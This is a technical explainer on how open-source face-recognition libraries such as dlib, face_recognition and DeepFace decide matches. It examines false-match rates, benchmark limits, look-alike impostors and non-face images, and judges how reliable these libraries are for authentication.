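# Reliability of open-source face-recognition libraries: false matches, non-face images and use for authentication

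## How open-source face-recognition libraries decide that two images match

Open-source face-recognition libraries, including dlib, face_recognition, InsightFace and DeepFace, all use the same method to decide whether two images show the same person. A neural network converts each face image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the software reports a match when the two embeddings are close together. Developers can run these libraries with a few lines of Python. They use them to sort photo collections and name people in video, and some use them for authentication, where a match unlocks an account or a door.

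Developers of the best-known models report accuracies above 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of 13,233 web photographs. That accuracy may not carry over to logins, because nobody in those photographs was trying to impersonate someone else.

### One login attempt, step by step

When a user enrols with a single photo, the program computes the photo's embedding and stores it as the enrolled template. Later, when someone claims to be that user, the camera takes a new image, called the probe, and the program has to decide whether it matches the template.

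face_recognition, a small Python package built on dlib, first searches the probe image for rectangles that contain a face. Its default detector uses a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records the directions in which brightness changes across the image. This detector is faster on an ordinary processor than the package's neural-network detector, but less accurate. Another model places five landmark points on the facial features inside each rectangle. dlib uses these points to rotate the crop and scale it to a standard size, so that the eyes and nose always land in roughly the same place. The recognition network then converts the aligned crop into 128 numbers.

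The package then computes the Euclidean distance between the template and the probe's embedding, each a list of 128 numbers. It subtracts one from the other number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the distance is 0.6 or less, the comparison function returns True.

Three numbers in place of 128 are enough to show how this works. Let the enrolled template be (0.10, 0.40, −0.20).

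- A probe with the embedding (0.30, 0.20, 0.00) differs from it by 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. The squares add up to 0.12, the distance is about 0.35, and the verdict is "same person".
- A probe with the embedding (0.50, −0.10, 0.10) differs by 0.4, −0.5 and 0.3. The squares add up to 0.50, the distance is about 0.71, and the verdict is "different people".

*Face Recognition*, the introductory page of the face_recognition project, gives an example in which a photograph of Barack Obama is at a distance of 0.379 from the stored one. The page also shows how to set a stricter threshold, using 0.54 as its example. Two images at a distance of 0.57 would therefore be judged the same person under the default threshold of 0.6, but different people under the stricter one. A True or False result also doesn't show how close the call was, since distances of 0.1 and 0.599 both give True under the default.

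A caller who already knows where the faces are can pass their rectangles to face_recognition, which then skips detection and computes an embedding for whatever each rectangle contains. This is one way an image without a face can enter the comparison.

DeepFace, a package that puts many recognition models behind one interface, follows the same pipeline but divides it into five stages (detect, align, normalize, represent, verify). Its defaults differ at nearly every stage. It finds faces with a detector from the OpenCV image library, computes embeddings with the VGG-Face network, and compares them by cosine similarity, which measures how close two embeddings are in direction and ignores their lengths.

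### How training gives a distance its meaning

A distance of 0.6 means nothing until somebody has trained a network to make it mean something. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described the approach that the open-source projects took up. The three Google researchers trained their network on distances directly, using three images at a time: an anchor a, a positive p (another image of the same person) and a negative n (an image of someone else). Training minimises the triplet loss, summed over many such triplets:

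L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and α is a margin, which the researchers set to 0.2. The loss is zero if the squared distance from the anchor to the negative, an image of a different person, exceeds the squared distance to the positive, an image of the same person, by at least the margin. Otherwise, the loss equals the shortfall. If the squared distance to the positive is 0.5 and to the negative 0.6, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the squared distance to the negative is 0.8, the sum is below zero, so the loss is zero and the triplet causes no further adjustment.

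Most random triplets are of this useless kind, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Schroff and colleagues picked theirs from batches of around 1,800 images. They preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away than the positive but still within the margin, because early in training the hardest negatives could make the network give every image the same embedding. They also scaled each embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere and squared distances run from 0 to 4.

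Triplet loss trains a network to place images of the same person closer together than images of different people, but it doesn't set the distance below which two images count as a match. Someone has to choose that threshold afterwards, using labelled pairs. For LFW, Schroff and colleagues chose it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, and across the different splits the best value was nearly always 1.242. Their paper defines distance as squared Euclidean distance, so if 1.242 follows that definition, it corresponds to a plain Euclidean distance of about 1.11. In that case, a developer who copies 1.242 into code that computes plain distances would unknowingly loosen the test.

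dlib builds the threshold into the training itself. According to dlib's *loss abstract.h*, the documentation of its loss functions, a pair of images at distance d contributes one of two amounts:

same person: max(0, d − 0.6 + 0.04)

different people: max(0, 0.6 − d + 0.04)

The default distance threshold in training is 0.6, with a margin of 0.04. A same-person pair adds nothing to the loss if its distance is 0.56 or less, and a different-person pair adds nothing if its distance is 0.64 or more. At a distance of 0.62, a same-person pair adds 0.06 to the loss. A different-person pair at that distance is on the correct side of the threshold but still adds 0.02 because it is within the margin. Any batch contains far more different-person pairs than same-person pairs, so if there are N same-person pairs, the algorithm counts only the N different-person pairs with the smallest distances.

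The default threshold of 0.6 comes from this training. The documentation calls it a "natural decision boundary", another dlib example program, `dnn_metric_learning_ex.cpp`, reuses the training threshold for testing, and face_recognition adopts the same number. It is a reasonable starting point, but training only pushes pairs in the training set to the correct sides of 0.6. Users have to measure how well the threshold works for people outside that set.

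In the comments under *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017), the post that announced dlib's model, one user reported better results with a threshold of 0.45. Davis King, dlib's author, agreed that different uses and datasets would probably benefit from another threshold. The same user had found, in a set of 200 people, that the model was poor at telling African-Americans aged 25 to 40 apart. King replied that white men were over-represented in his training data, although he had tried to correct for this. face_recognition carries a warning that the model was trained on adults and easily mixes up children at a threshold of 0.6.

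A threshold also applies only to the distance measure it was set for. Another commenter under dlib's announcement compared LFW faces by cosine similarity and got values above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, for different people. King replied that they should use Euclidean distance, as the example program does.

*Deep Face Recognition with ArcFace in Keras and Python* (2020), a tutorial by DeepFace's author on ArcFace, a later recognition network, uses the images from DeepFace's own unit tests to find the best cut-off for each metric: 0.687 for cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), 4.16 for Euclidean distance, and 1.13 for Euclidean distance after scaling the embeddings to length 1. The first and last cut-offs should be equivalent, because for vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, but 1.13 corresponds to a cosine distance of about 0.64.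 A pair at a cosine distance of 0.66 therefore counts as the same person under the first cut-off and as two people under the last, although both metrics rank all pairs identically. Both cut-offs gave the same precision, recall and accuracy on the test images, presumably because few or none of the pairs fell between them, so this small set could not fix the cut-off more precisely.

### Who made the libraries, and which are alive in 2026

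Schroff and colleagues trained Google's FaceNet, a research system, on 100 to 200 million face crops of about 8 million people, a scale that no volunteer project matched. The code that developers download under the name FaceNet was written by other people. A reply in sjc's forum thread *Good Backup Recognition Model?* points to two of these implementations, David Sandberg's for TensorFlow and nyoki-mtl's for Keras. The figures in the Google paper apply to Google's network and data, so each implementation needs its own test. DeepFace's developers disclose that the library uses re-implementations of models whose original researchers published no trained weights, and that its results can differ from the published ones.

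King released dlib's pretrained model on 12 February 2017 and placed it in the public domain. His announcement describes a network with 29 convolutional layers, trained on about 3 million images of 7,485 people, roughly a thousandth as many people as in Google's training set. About half the images came from two academic collections, and King scraped the rest from the internet. He then cleaned the full set through repeated training and extensive manual review. He excluded people who appear in LFW so that the model's result on that benchmark would be valid.

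A month later, on 13 March 2017, Adam Geitgey's face_recognition had its first working release, according to face_recognition's *History*. It wrapped King's network, rather than a new one, in a handful of simple functions, and this made it very popular. *face recognition*, a package page on PythonFix, lists about 56,000 GitHub stars and 833 open issues.

The project has since gone quiet. Its history ends with version 1.4.0 in September 2020, and RepoPi's *ageitgey face recognition* dates the latest change to the code to August 2024. People go on installing it all the same. data.code.gouv.fr's *face recognition*, a French government record of software packages, showed 136,914 downloads in a month in July 2026, for a package whose latest release was then more than six years old. (That age fits version 1.3.0 of February 2020, so 1.4.0 may never have reached the public package index.)

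dlib itself is in active development. dlib's *Release notes* (2026) list version 20.0 under 27 May 2025 and version 20.1 under 14 November 2026, with long lists of changes to other parts of the library and no new face-recognition model under either. A developer who installs face_recognition today gets, in all likelihood, the network of 2017.

The newer packages, DeepFace and InsightFace, are more active. DeepFace, by Sefik Ilkin Serengil, reached version 0.0.102 on 9 October 2026, and pepy.tech's *deepface* page lists 15.5 million downloads in all and about 77,500 in the last 30 days. It shares its name with an older recognition network, which is one of the models it wraps. Many developers obtain ArcFace through InsightFace, but sources disagree on that package's current version. An unofficial mirror of InsightFace's *python package* page dates versions 1.0 and 1.0.1 to 23 May 2026, while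 Cloudsmith's *insightface*, a vendor's catalogue entry, still listed 0.7.3 as current in June, with about 140,000 downloads a week. InsightFace's licence terms differ from dlib's and matter to anyone building a product, because the code is free for commercial use but the pretrained models are limited to non-commercial academic research unless the user buys a licence, according to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* page.

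Download counts include automated builds (pepy.tech says this of its own counts), so they are a poor guide to how many systems run the software, let alone how many use it for authentication. RepoPi lists user authentication among the common uses of face_recognition, but this is a catalogue description, not a survey.

### Verification, identification and two kinds of error

A library can use the same comparison for verification or identification. Verification (1:1) compares a probe with the template of one claimed identity, as when a user types a name and then looks into the camera. Identification (1:N) compares a probe with the templates of many enrolled people and returns any matches, as when a door camera is used to identify an arriving employee.

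A comparison can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the software declares to be matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it declares to be non-matches. Schroff and colleagues call the FMR the false accept rate, and they define a validation rate equal to 1 minus the FNMR.

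Raising the threshold accepts more same-person pairs and more different-person pairs, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) falls and the false match rate (FMR) rises. Neither rate is enough to judge accuracy on its own, since software that rejects everybody has an FMR of zero. On a held-out set of Google's own images, the best network in the FaceNet paper accepted 89.4% of same-person pairs at a threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1%, so its FNMR was 10.6%.

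Identification makes a false match more likely because it compares each face with many enrolled people. With a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% per comparison and 1,000 people enrolled, a stranger has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them. This assumes the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true of real faces.

### What authentication adds

Authentication uses the same comparison to decide whether to let someone in, and the person at the camera may be trying to fool it. The false match rate (FMR) describes "zero-effort impostors", who present their own unaltered faces against someone else's template, but a real attacker can do more than that.

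An FMR is an average over pairs of photographed people, but an opponent can choose which image to present. They need only one image x, held up to the camera or uploaded, for which the distance between f(x) and the template is at or below the threshold. A low FMR doesn't rule out such an image. A network could separate every pair of faces in a test set and still place an untested image within 0.6 of a given user. Whether such images exist and how much work it takes to find them are empirical questions that tests on ordinary photographs can't settle.

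The opponent may also try repeatedly. At an FMR of 0.1%, a hundred different unaltered faces together have nearly a 10% chance of producing a match, again assuming independence. Deliberately altered images can do better if the system reveals information about each attempt. face_recognition can print the distance for each match so that a developer can tune the threshold. If a login showed that distance to the person at the camera after every attempt, an opponent could see whether each altered image had come closer to matching. The comparison function keeps no record of earlier attempts, so the program that calls it has to impose any limit on them.

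A single false match can give an attacker access to the account, whereas a false non-match delays the legitimate user by a few seconds while they look into the camera again.

None of this makes the software unsuitable for the uses its developers intended. Schroff and colleagues present grouping a user's personal photos as a main application, and King's demonstration sorts pictures of bald action heroes by person. Nobody chooses the photos in an album to deceive the software, and a wrong label there does little harm. The smallest network in the FaceNet paper accepted only 51.9% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, but Schroff and colleagues still judged it accurate enough for clustering, which seems right.

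The sample program on face_recognition's introductory page prints "It's a picture of me!" when a comparison succeeds. That is enough for a photo album, but a login has to establish that the user is present. A match does not establish this, because a printed photograph of the user held up to the camera is also a picture of the user.

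## What benchmark accuracy shows about false matches

LFW accuracy is the share of 6,000 pairs of web photographs that the software labels correctly. Half the pairs show the same person, and half show different people. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014) sets out the benchmark's rules, which require the software to label each pair "same" or "different". The label depends on the threshold, so a published accuracy applies to only one threshold.

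The photographs show 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear more than once. According to the curators' page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the only constraint on the photographs was that a standard face detector had found a face in each. LFW therefore doesn't test what a library does with an image that has no face.

### From a percentage to a count of errors

King's score of 99.38% for dlib leaves 0.62% of the 6,000 pairs, or about 37, with a wrong answer. The 99.63% that Schroff and colleagues reported for FaceNet leaves about 22. Because the test has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the score weights the two error rates equally:

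accuracy = 1 − (FMR + FNMR) / 2

Only false matches help an impostor, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate them from missed matches. King's announcement doesn't break down dlib's 37 errors on LFW by type, so its false match rate (FMR) on that benchmark could be anywhere from zero, if none were false matches, to about 1 in 80, if all were. If the errors were evenly split, dlib accepted about 19 of the 3,000 different-person pairs, an FMR of 0.62%, or roughly 1 in 160.

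There is no strong reason to expect errors to split evenly between false matches and false non-matches. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, loosening the test slightly would add about as many false matches as it would remove false non-matches. This balance applies only to the pairs closest to the threshold, so the total numbers of false matches and false non-matches can still be quite different.

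The same conversion works for ArcFace. *Deep Face Recognition with ArcFace in Keras and Python* reports accuracies of 99.83% for the original and 99.40% for the re-implementation the tutorial uses.

| Model | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs | FMR if half the errors are false matches | FMR if all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 99.38% | 37 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 80 |
| FaceNet (Google) | 99.63% | 22 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 135 |
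| ArcFace, original | 99.83% | 10 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 295 |
| ArcFace, Keras re-implementation | 99.40% | 36 | 1 in 165 | 1 in 85 |

The ArcFace re-implementation made about three and a half times as many mistakes as the original, though the tutorial's author took the small gap between their scores as a sign that the re-implementation was robust.

Labeling errors in LFW affect the highest scores. The curators list seven pairs labeled "same" that show two different people (their text still says six), and they leave the labels uncorrected so that new results stay comparable with old ones. Software that judged every pair correctly would therefore score only 99.88%. Up to seven of the original ArcFace's ten errors could be correct answers that were marked wrong. These labels can also hide false matches, since a network that wrongly accepts one of the seven pairs gets credit for it.

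Human scores give some idea of how hard the pairs are. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of work on the benchmark by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, reports that people score 99.2%, slightly below dlib. People still scored 94.27% when the experimenters cut the face out of each picture and left only hair, body and background. Many of the photographs show celebrities the participants had seen before, and the benchmark's rules don't allow software that advantage. The 94.27% score shows that people can sort many LFW pairs without seeing a face. It doesn't show that the libraries rely on the background, because they crop most of it out before they compute an embedding.

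### How low a rate 3,000 pairs can support

Suppose a network made no false match at all on LFW. Its true FMR could still be above zero, because 3,000 comparisons might simply be too few to produce one. If the true rate is p and the comparisons are independent, the chance that n of them all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

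(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. LFW has 3,000 different-person pairs, so n = 3,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. A network with that true FMR would produce no false matches on those pairs about one time in twenty, so even a perfect result can't support a claim of a lower FMR. Supporting an FMR of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

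When a test records errors, the true error rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. If dlib made 19 false matches, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 11 to 30, which puts the false match rate (FMR) between about 1 in 260 and 1 in 100. This range covers only sampling error, not the uncertainty about how dlib's errors split between false matches and false non-matches.

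Both calculations assume independent comparisons, but LFW's aren't fully independent because some photographs appear in more than one pair. One photograph labelled Janica Kostelic, for example, appears in both a same-person pair and a different-person pair. A photograph that the network handles badly can therefore cause several errors, so 3,000 overlapping pairs provide less information than 3,000 separate ones.

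Developers sometimes set thresholds on far smaller datasets than LFW. In the 2020 ArcFace tutorial, DeepFace's author chose the thresholds from 276 labelled pairs, 37 of the same person and 239 of different people, using a decision-tree algorithm to find the distance that best separated the two groups. For cosine distance, the tutorial reports a precision of 0.98, recall of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.97.

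A precision of 0.98 is impossible here under the usual definition, the share of declared matches that are correct. With 37 same-person pairs, a single false match would limit precision to 37/38, or 0.97, and no false matches would make it 1.00. The scores fit if the author averaged each one over the two classes. In that case, there were no false matches among the 239 different-person pairs and 8 false non-matches among the 37 same-person pairs.

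By the rule of three, finding no false matches in 239 comparisons shows with 95% confidence only that the FMR is below about 1 in 80. Even that bound is optimistic, because the author tested the threshold on the same pairs the algorithm used to choose it. The pairs probably overlap heavily as well. The set has 276 pairs, exactly the number that 24 photographs can form, which suggests that it came from only 24 photographs. The false non-match rate (FNMR) on this set was 8 in 37, or 22%. The test was enough to find a workable default threshold for a tutorial, but not to estimate how often a system would accept a stranger.

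### Repeated attempts and more enrolled people

An FMR of 1 in 160 may sound tolerable for a single attempt. The chance of at least one false match in m independent comparisons is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The number of comparisons, m, equals the number of attempts in verification. Identification compares each attempt with all N enrolled templates, so k attempts require m = kN comparisons. If ten strangers each try once at a door with 100 enrolled employees, the system makes 1,000 comparisons.

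| FMR per comparison | 10 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 160 | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

At dlib's assumed rate, the chance of a false match passes one half after 111 comparisons. In the door example, the ten strangers would produce about six false matches on average. That average is m × p, even when the comparisons aren't independent.

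By the same formula, the FMR has to be about 1 in 100,000 to keep a stranger's chance of matching any of 1,000 enrolled people below 1%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 comparisons between different people without a false match, a hundred times as many as LFW contains.

Independence matters more here than in the rule of three. A person who presents the same unaltered face a hundred times gets nearly the same embedding each time, so their real chance of a false match is well below the 47% in the table. A hundred different people come much closer to it. Some faces are also more prone to false matches than others. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), a report on algorithms that developers submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyses how false matches concentrate in certain images. An average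 FMR doesn't show this variation, and an attacker who could find out which users are easiest to match would start with them.

The curators of LFW warn that results on pairs are a poor guide to 1:N searches. Phan and Nguyen (2021), in *DeepFace-EMD*, ran such a search on LFW's own photographs with a small 18-layer version of ArcFace. They took the 9,164 images of people who appear at least twice and searched for each image's closest match among the rest. The closest match showed the right person 98.48% of the time, so about 140 images were matched to the wrong person.

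They then cropped every LFW photograph at random to 70% of its size, enlarged the crop and searched the full set of originals for a match. Accuracy fell to 87.35%, even though the set included the uncropped version of each photograph. Small changes in framing can apparently reduce accuracy considerably, at least for a network of this size.

When face recognition controls a door, the danger is that it will accept someone who isn't enrolled. Phan and Nguyen's experiment didn't test this, because everyone they searched for was in the gallery and the software always returned the nearest image without applying a threshold. Learned-Miller and colleagues call this closed-set identification. In open-set identification, the software must also recognise when a face belongs to nobody in the gallery.

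### People whom LFW barely covers

Accuracy on LFW is an average over the people in the set. The curators state that it has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities have little or no representation. Poor lighting, extreme poses and partly covered faces are also uncommon. The curators say they published LFW to help researchers make progress in face verification, not to provide ["a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment"]. They refer readers who need such an assessment to resources such as NIST's tests.

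Simple arithmetic supports their warning about subgroups. If a group makes up 5% of the people in a test and the pairs are random, both people belong to that group in only 0.25% of different-person pairs, or seven or eight out of 3,000. Even if the software got all of these right, the true FMR within the group could be as high as about one third.

In the comments under his announcement of dlib's face-recognition model, King acknowledged that LFW, like his own training data, over-represents white men. A network that tells white men apart well, but other people less well, would therefore lose little accuracy on LFW. The reported trouble with children and African-American adults would hardly affect dlib's LFW score.

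In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) tested the models in DeepFace on sets that were more deliberately balanced by demographic group. They mainly studied software that disguises faces, but first measured how well each model recognised undisguised ones. One set contains 100 people in each of eight groups (white, Black, Asian and Indian men and women). They drew the impostor for each comparison from the same demographic group, so that the software couldn't reject a pair merely because one photograph showed a young woman and the other an old man.

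The results were far below the LFW scores. At a threshold that accepted 10% of different-person pairs, dlib accepted 77% of same-person pairs, FaceNet 78% and ArcFace 84%. The researchers chose this lenient false match rate because the acceptance rates for same-person pairs at stricter settings, such as 0.01%, were too low to be useful.

The results surprised them, and they repeated the test on LFW. The models did much better there, but still well below the figures in the original papers. At the thresholds with the highest F1 score (a measure that balances missed matches against false ones), the best models had an FMR close to 5%. By the formula above, an FMR of 5% limits accuracy on balanced pairs to at most 97.5%, whatever the FNMR.

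These numbers are not the libraries' true error rates. The images in one dataset are so poor that one of the five face detectors found a face in almost none of them, and another found one in only 28%. The researchers add that DeepFace's re-implementations may account for part of the gap. But a developer who installs DeepFace gets the same re-implementations, and so has no better reason to expect 99% accuracy.

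Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues also compared demographic groups. ArcFace accepted fewer genuine pairs of white women and Asian men than of other groups in two datasets, while Black people had the highest acceptance rates in two. The fairness measure covers only same-person pairs, so it reflects the FNMR but not the risk of false matches. A group with a high acceptance rate may also have more false matches. If a network places one group's faces closer together than those of other groups, a single threshold will produce fewer false non-matches and more false matches for that group. To check for this, testers have to count each group's false matches at the same threshold. Grother and colleagues did this for the algorithms in NIST's test, with separate tables for region of birth, country of birth and age.

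### Look-alikes

The researchers who built Fine-Grained LFW (FGLFW), a variant of the benchmark, argue on *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* that almost all of LFW's different-person pairs are easy to tell apart, whereas a determined impostor would look for someone similar. They asked crowdworkers to find 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people among the LFW photographs and used these to replace the original pairs, which were random.

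*Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy fell by 10% to 20% for the systems tested. If these are percentage points, a fall of 10 points means 600 more errors. The same-person pairs did not change, so at an unchanged threshold all 600 would be false matches, and the FMR on look-alikes would be at least 20%. The FGLFW test dates from 2017, and newer networks may well do better.

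Rathgeb and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer commercial system. They set its thresholds in the usual way, on about 3.7 million comparisons between different people, which is enough to support very low FMRs. They then tested it on 389 pairs of unrelated look-alikes, mostly celebrities, from a collection they had assembled by searching the web for terms such as "lookalikes". They repeated the test on a second set of 4,305 impersonation pairs, called Disguised Faces in the Wild (DFW).

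| FMR on random pairs | Web look-alikes accepted | DFW impersonators accepted | Genuine pairs rejected (web look-alike test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.4% | 39.7% | 0.00% |
| 0.1% | 29.8% | 17.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 0.17% |

At the strictest setting, about one web look-alike in six matched, although the threshold was set to let through only one random stranger in 10,000. Tightening the threshold from the first row to the last cut the FMR on random pairs by a factor of 100, but cut the success rate of the web look-alikes only by a factor of three. Rathgeb and colleagues conclude that setting thresholds on random pairs leads to overestimating a system's security.

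These look-alikes are extreme cases, since people had already noticed the resemblance and posted it online. An attacker who wants to get into one particular account may not know anyone who looks that much like its owner. The result is more worrying where an attacker can choose among many accounts and look for the user they most resemble. Neither attack requires a mask or an altered image, because the impostors present their own faces.

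Rathgeb and colleagues got more encouraging results in the same paper with an open-source network, ArcFace. They measured the Euclidean distance between its embeddings. At the threshold where the share of look-alikes accepted equalled the share of genuine pairs rejected, both were 3.71%. A classifier trained on the differences between embeddings reduced this to about 2.6%. So ArcFace's embeddings separate most look-alikes from genuine pairs. But even at that distance threshold, ArcFace would accept about one look-alike in 27. The threshold also came from tests on look-alikes, so a developer who tunes on random pairs has no reason to choose it.

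### How NIST measures the same thing

Unlike LFW, NIST's test first fixes the FMR at a low value and then reports how many genuine pairs each algorithm misses. In their July 2017 report, Grother and colleagues used an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for most image types and added 1 in a million for visa photographs.

Their "wild" category is the closest to LFW because its images resemble photojournalism and the subjects weren't cooperating. The best algorithm in that category missed 31.9% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Five months earlier, King had published dlib's LFW accuracy of 99.38% and called it comparable to other state-of-the-art models. The two results are compatible because they come from different photographs, and because a network can classify 6,000 balanced pairs almost perfectly and still miss many genuine pairs when the threshold is strict enough to reject 9,999 of every 10,000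 pairs of different people.

Visa photographs were much easier to match, but there too algorithms missed more genuine pairs at a stricter FMR. One algorithm from N-Tech Lab missed 2.5% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 8.3% at 1 in a million. One from Rank One Computing missed 17.1% and 42.0%. Accuracy at a single lenient threshold doesn't show which algorithm will lose less accuracy at a stricter one.

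Commercial algorithms have improved greatly since then. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a 2026 round of the test, which NIST now calls the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The 1:1 ranking included more than 350 algorithms. The vendor Iris ID's algorithm came 112th in a category that compares border photographs with each other, and it missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in a million.

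That FMR is about 6,000 times lower than the 1 in 160 inferred for dlib, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Border photographs are more uniform than pictures from the web, and dlib's figure comes from a threshold that wasn't chosen for security. LFW has about a thousand times too few different-person pairs to show how many genuine pairs dlib would miss at an FMR of 1 in a million.

Neither dlib nor FaceNet was among the 27 algorithms in the 2017 report. At least one open-source project has entered NIST's test since. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an undated news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists InsightFace among the top performers in 1:1 verification but doesn't specify which model the project submitted. The ranking shows that an open-source project can compete with commercial vendors, but developers can't assume that the free model they download is the one NIST tested.

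## Why an image without a face still receives a match score

The embedding network turns any crop into an embedding and has no output that means "not a face". The program can compute the distance between that embedding and every enrolled template, so a picture of a brick wall receives a match score just as a portrait does, and the program compares both scores with the same threshold.

Training doesn't determine where a network places the embedding of an image without a face, such as a photo of brickwork. Schroff and colleagues ran a face detector on each image and trained FaceNet on tight crops around the faces it found. King also trained dlib's network on faces. Neither training loss contains a term for non-face images, so the embedding of such an image may be close to someone's template or far from all of them.

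A reject option is an output for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The libraries instead rely on the face detector to stop a non-face image before it reaches the network, and on the threshold to reject the image's embedding if the detector lets it through.

### How a non-face image reaches the network

Sometimes the detector finds a face where there is none. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that used photographs of students taken from 100 to 150 metres away. One team entered MTCNN, a public detector that DeepFace also offers, and changed only its minimum face size. Detectors give each detection a confidence value, so the organisers could vary the cut-off and count how many faces a detector found for a given number of false detections.

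| False detections allowed | Faces found by MTCNN, out of 36,153 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3,211 |
| 1,000 | 18,772 |
| No limit (fewer than 10,000 occurred) | 33,691 |

Some of these false detections were real faces that the labellers had missed. Detection is also much easier with a login camera, which has one large face in front of it. But the same trade-off applies, and a developer who loosens a detector because it keeps missing users will also get more false detections from the background. Drawings can also be detected as faces. One commenter under dlib's announcement complained that its detector worked on anime faces less than half the time, but even that rate would be too high for a login.

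A program using face_recognition can also bypass the detector by supplying its own rectangles through the parameter `known_face_locations`. No later step in the source code checks for a face, so the calling program has to make sure each rectangle contains one. King told a dlib user that the landmark model "just requires a rectangle", which could come from any source as long as it was on the right object.

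This parameter is useful because the embedding function's own search always uses the HOG detector, so a developer who wants the more accurate neural-network detector has to run it separately and pass on its rectangles. Doing so is as safe as the detector that supplies them. Passing on a fixed outline in which users are supposed to place their faces is much less safe, because anything that fills the outline then gets an embedding. With the default settings, if the HOG detector finds no face, the function returns an empty list and the program has nothing to compare.

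By default, DeepFace also stops with an error if it finds no face. Its documentation suggests setting `enforce_detection` to False to avoid this error for low-resolution images. Developers can also choose "skip" instead of a detector.

DeepFace's tests run a completely black image with `enforce_detection` on and off. When it is on, which is the default, the functions that compute and compare embeddings raise an error. When it is off, the embedding function returns 4,096 numbers and the coordinates of a supposed face, and the comparison function returns an ordinary result. The test doesn't check whether that result is a match. It presumably is, since both inputs are the same black image, but that wouldn't show whether a black image would match a person. A developer with blurry webcam images has a reason to turn the setting off, and may not notice that the program now accepts images without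 faces.

### How often chance alone would produce a match

FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1. For two such embeddings u and v, with an angle θ between them,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

To illustrate their method, Schroff and colleagues show a few pairs of faces that a squared-distance threshold of 1.1 classifies correctly. A squared distance below 1.1 means a cosine similarity above 0.45.

If the embeddings of non-face images were spread evenly over the 128-dimensional sphere, their cosines with any given template would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.088. A match would need a cosine about five standard deviations above the mean. Under this distribution, the probability of that would be about 1 in 23 million per comparison, so in a search of 1,000 templates only about one non-face image in 23,000 would match anyone.

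Loosening the threshold slightly to 1.242, the value chosen on LFW, lowers the required cosine to 0.38 and sharply raises the probability that two evenly spread embeddings match, to about 1 in 210,000 (taking 1.242 as a squared distance). If half of FaceNet's 22 errors on LFW were false matches, it matched about 1 in 270 pairs of strangers, almost 800 times as many as an even spread would predict. The embeddings of faces are therefore probably not evenly spread, and there is no reason to assume that those of non-face images are.

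Chance matches are frequent only if embeddings lie close together, which can happen if they vary in far fewer than 128 independent directions. The table shows the probability of a match at a threshold of 1.1 if templates and non-face embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere with fewer dimensions.

| Independent directions | Chance of a match per comparison |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1 in 23 million |
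| 64 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 32 | 1 in 230 |
| 16 | 1 in 29 |

Embeddings can also cluster around a single point. If non-face images did this, they would match each other, but they would open an account only if its enrolled template lay in the same region, perhaps because the user enrolled with a badly blurred photo. Experiments have found a region where degraded faces of different people cluster. Attackers can also target regions where many ordinary templates lie close together.

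### Why a cosine of 0.9 need not be a match

The dlib user who got cosine similarities above 0.9 between different people in LFW seems to have found extremely crowded embeddings. Such values would almost never occur if embeddings were spread evenly over a 128-dimensional sphere. If dlib's embeddings had length 1, a cosine of 0.9 would also correspond to a Euclidean distance of about 0.45, well within the threshold of 0.6.

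But dlib doesn't scale its embeddings to length 1, and its loss depends only on the distances between them. Adding the same vector to every embedding would change the cosines but leave all the distances, and therefore the loss, as they were. Two numbers per embedding are enough to show this:

- The embeddings (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) have a cosine of −1 and a distance of 1.
- Adding (0, 3) to both gives (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), which have a cosine of about 0.95 and still a distance of 1.

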